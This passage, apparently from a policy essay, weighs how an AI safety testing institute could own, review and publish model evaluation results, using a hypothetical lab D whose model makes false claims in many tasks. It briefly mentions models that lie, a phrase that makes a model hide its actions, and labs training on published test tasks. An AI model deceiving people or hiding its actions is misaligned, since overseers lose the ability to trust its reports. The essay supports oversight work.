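| Private follow-up, such as finding out why D's model lies | The lab that pays | The lab that pays | The lab that pays |
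| Urgent hazards, such as a phrase that makes a model hide its actions | Depends on who found it and in which model | Possibly one lab | Possibly one lab |

The institute might publish a paper reporting that four unnamed models made false claims in 6 percent of tasks on average. Readers would not learn that one model had made more than 60 percent of those claims, or that D was selling it.

A neutral AI safety institute that followed the Health Effects Institute's practices would have one committee choose the tests and another review the findings. The Health Effects Institute also promises to be broadly open about its results, data and methods. A lab could publish a reply but not take part in the review, as in the institute's air pollution reanalysis.

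These practices need two adjustments for AI safety research. First, the facility would keep its current tasks secret until it replaced them, because a lab could train its model on published tasks. Exhaust research does not have this problem, since publishing a test does not change the fumes. Second, a full scientific review would be too slow for an urgent hazard. The private warnings between the Frontier Model Forum's members are a better precedent for such cases. The time limits below are invented.

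| With the changes | Who owns it? | Who may read it? | When is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods | The institute | Everyone | At once, except for tasks still in use |
| Results for one model | The institute owns the report, and the lab owns the model | Everyone | Within 60 days, after review and with the lab's reply |
| Private follow-up | The lab that pays | The lab that pays | When the lab chooses, but it may not claim a repair until the institute has retested the model and published the result |
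| Urgent hazards | The institute | Affected labs and government institutes within a day, then everyone | After a repair or 90 days, whichever comes first, without instructions for misuse |

D would have a reason to repair its model before day 60. It would also have a reason never to submit another one.

### If one lab withdraws its model

Suppose D leaves after the first year. Under IMEC's rules, it does not renew its contract, and its 15 percent stays secret. The next year's average falls from 6 to 3 percent even if no model has improved, because D's model, the worst, is no longer counted. The institute also loses a quarter of its income.

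With the changes, D's old score stays public beside the date D withdrew, and the institute reports each remaining model separately, so nobody mistakes D's absence for progress. Customers can ask D why it left. But the institute cannot test D's next model, and customers will soon learn little from the old score about what D is selling.

In a members' consortium, lab D might have used its vote to block publication before leaving. But the other labs might have persuaded it to stay, since a scandal at D could damage trust in all of them. If it left anyway, they would lose its engineers and its warnings about new hazards as well as its model.

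A three-year contract that tied funding to access would require D to provide two more years of access and another $20 million. D could break the contract and accept a lawsuit, which a rich company might prefer to a second bad score. Under the later stage of Hassabis's plan, D could avoid the test only by keeping its new model out of the American market.
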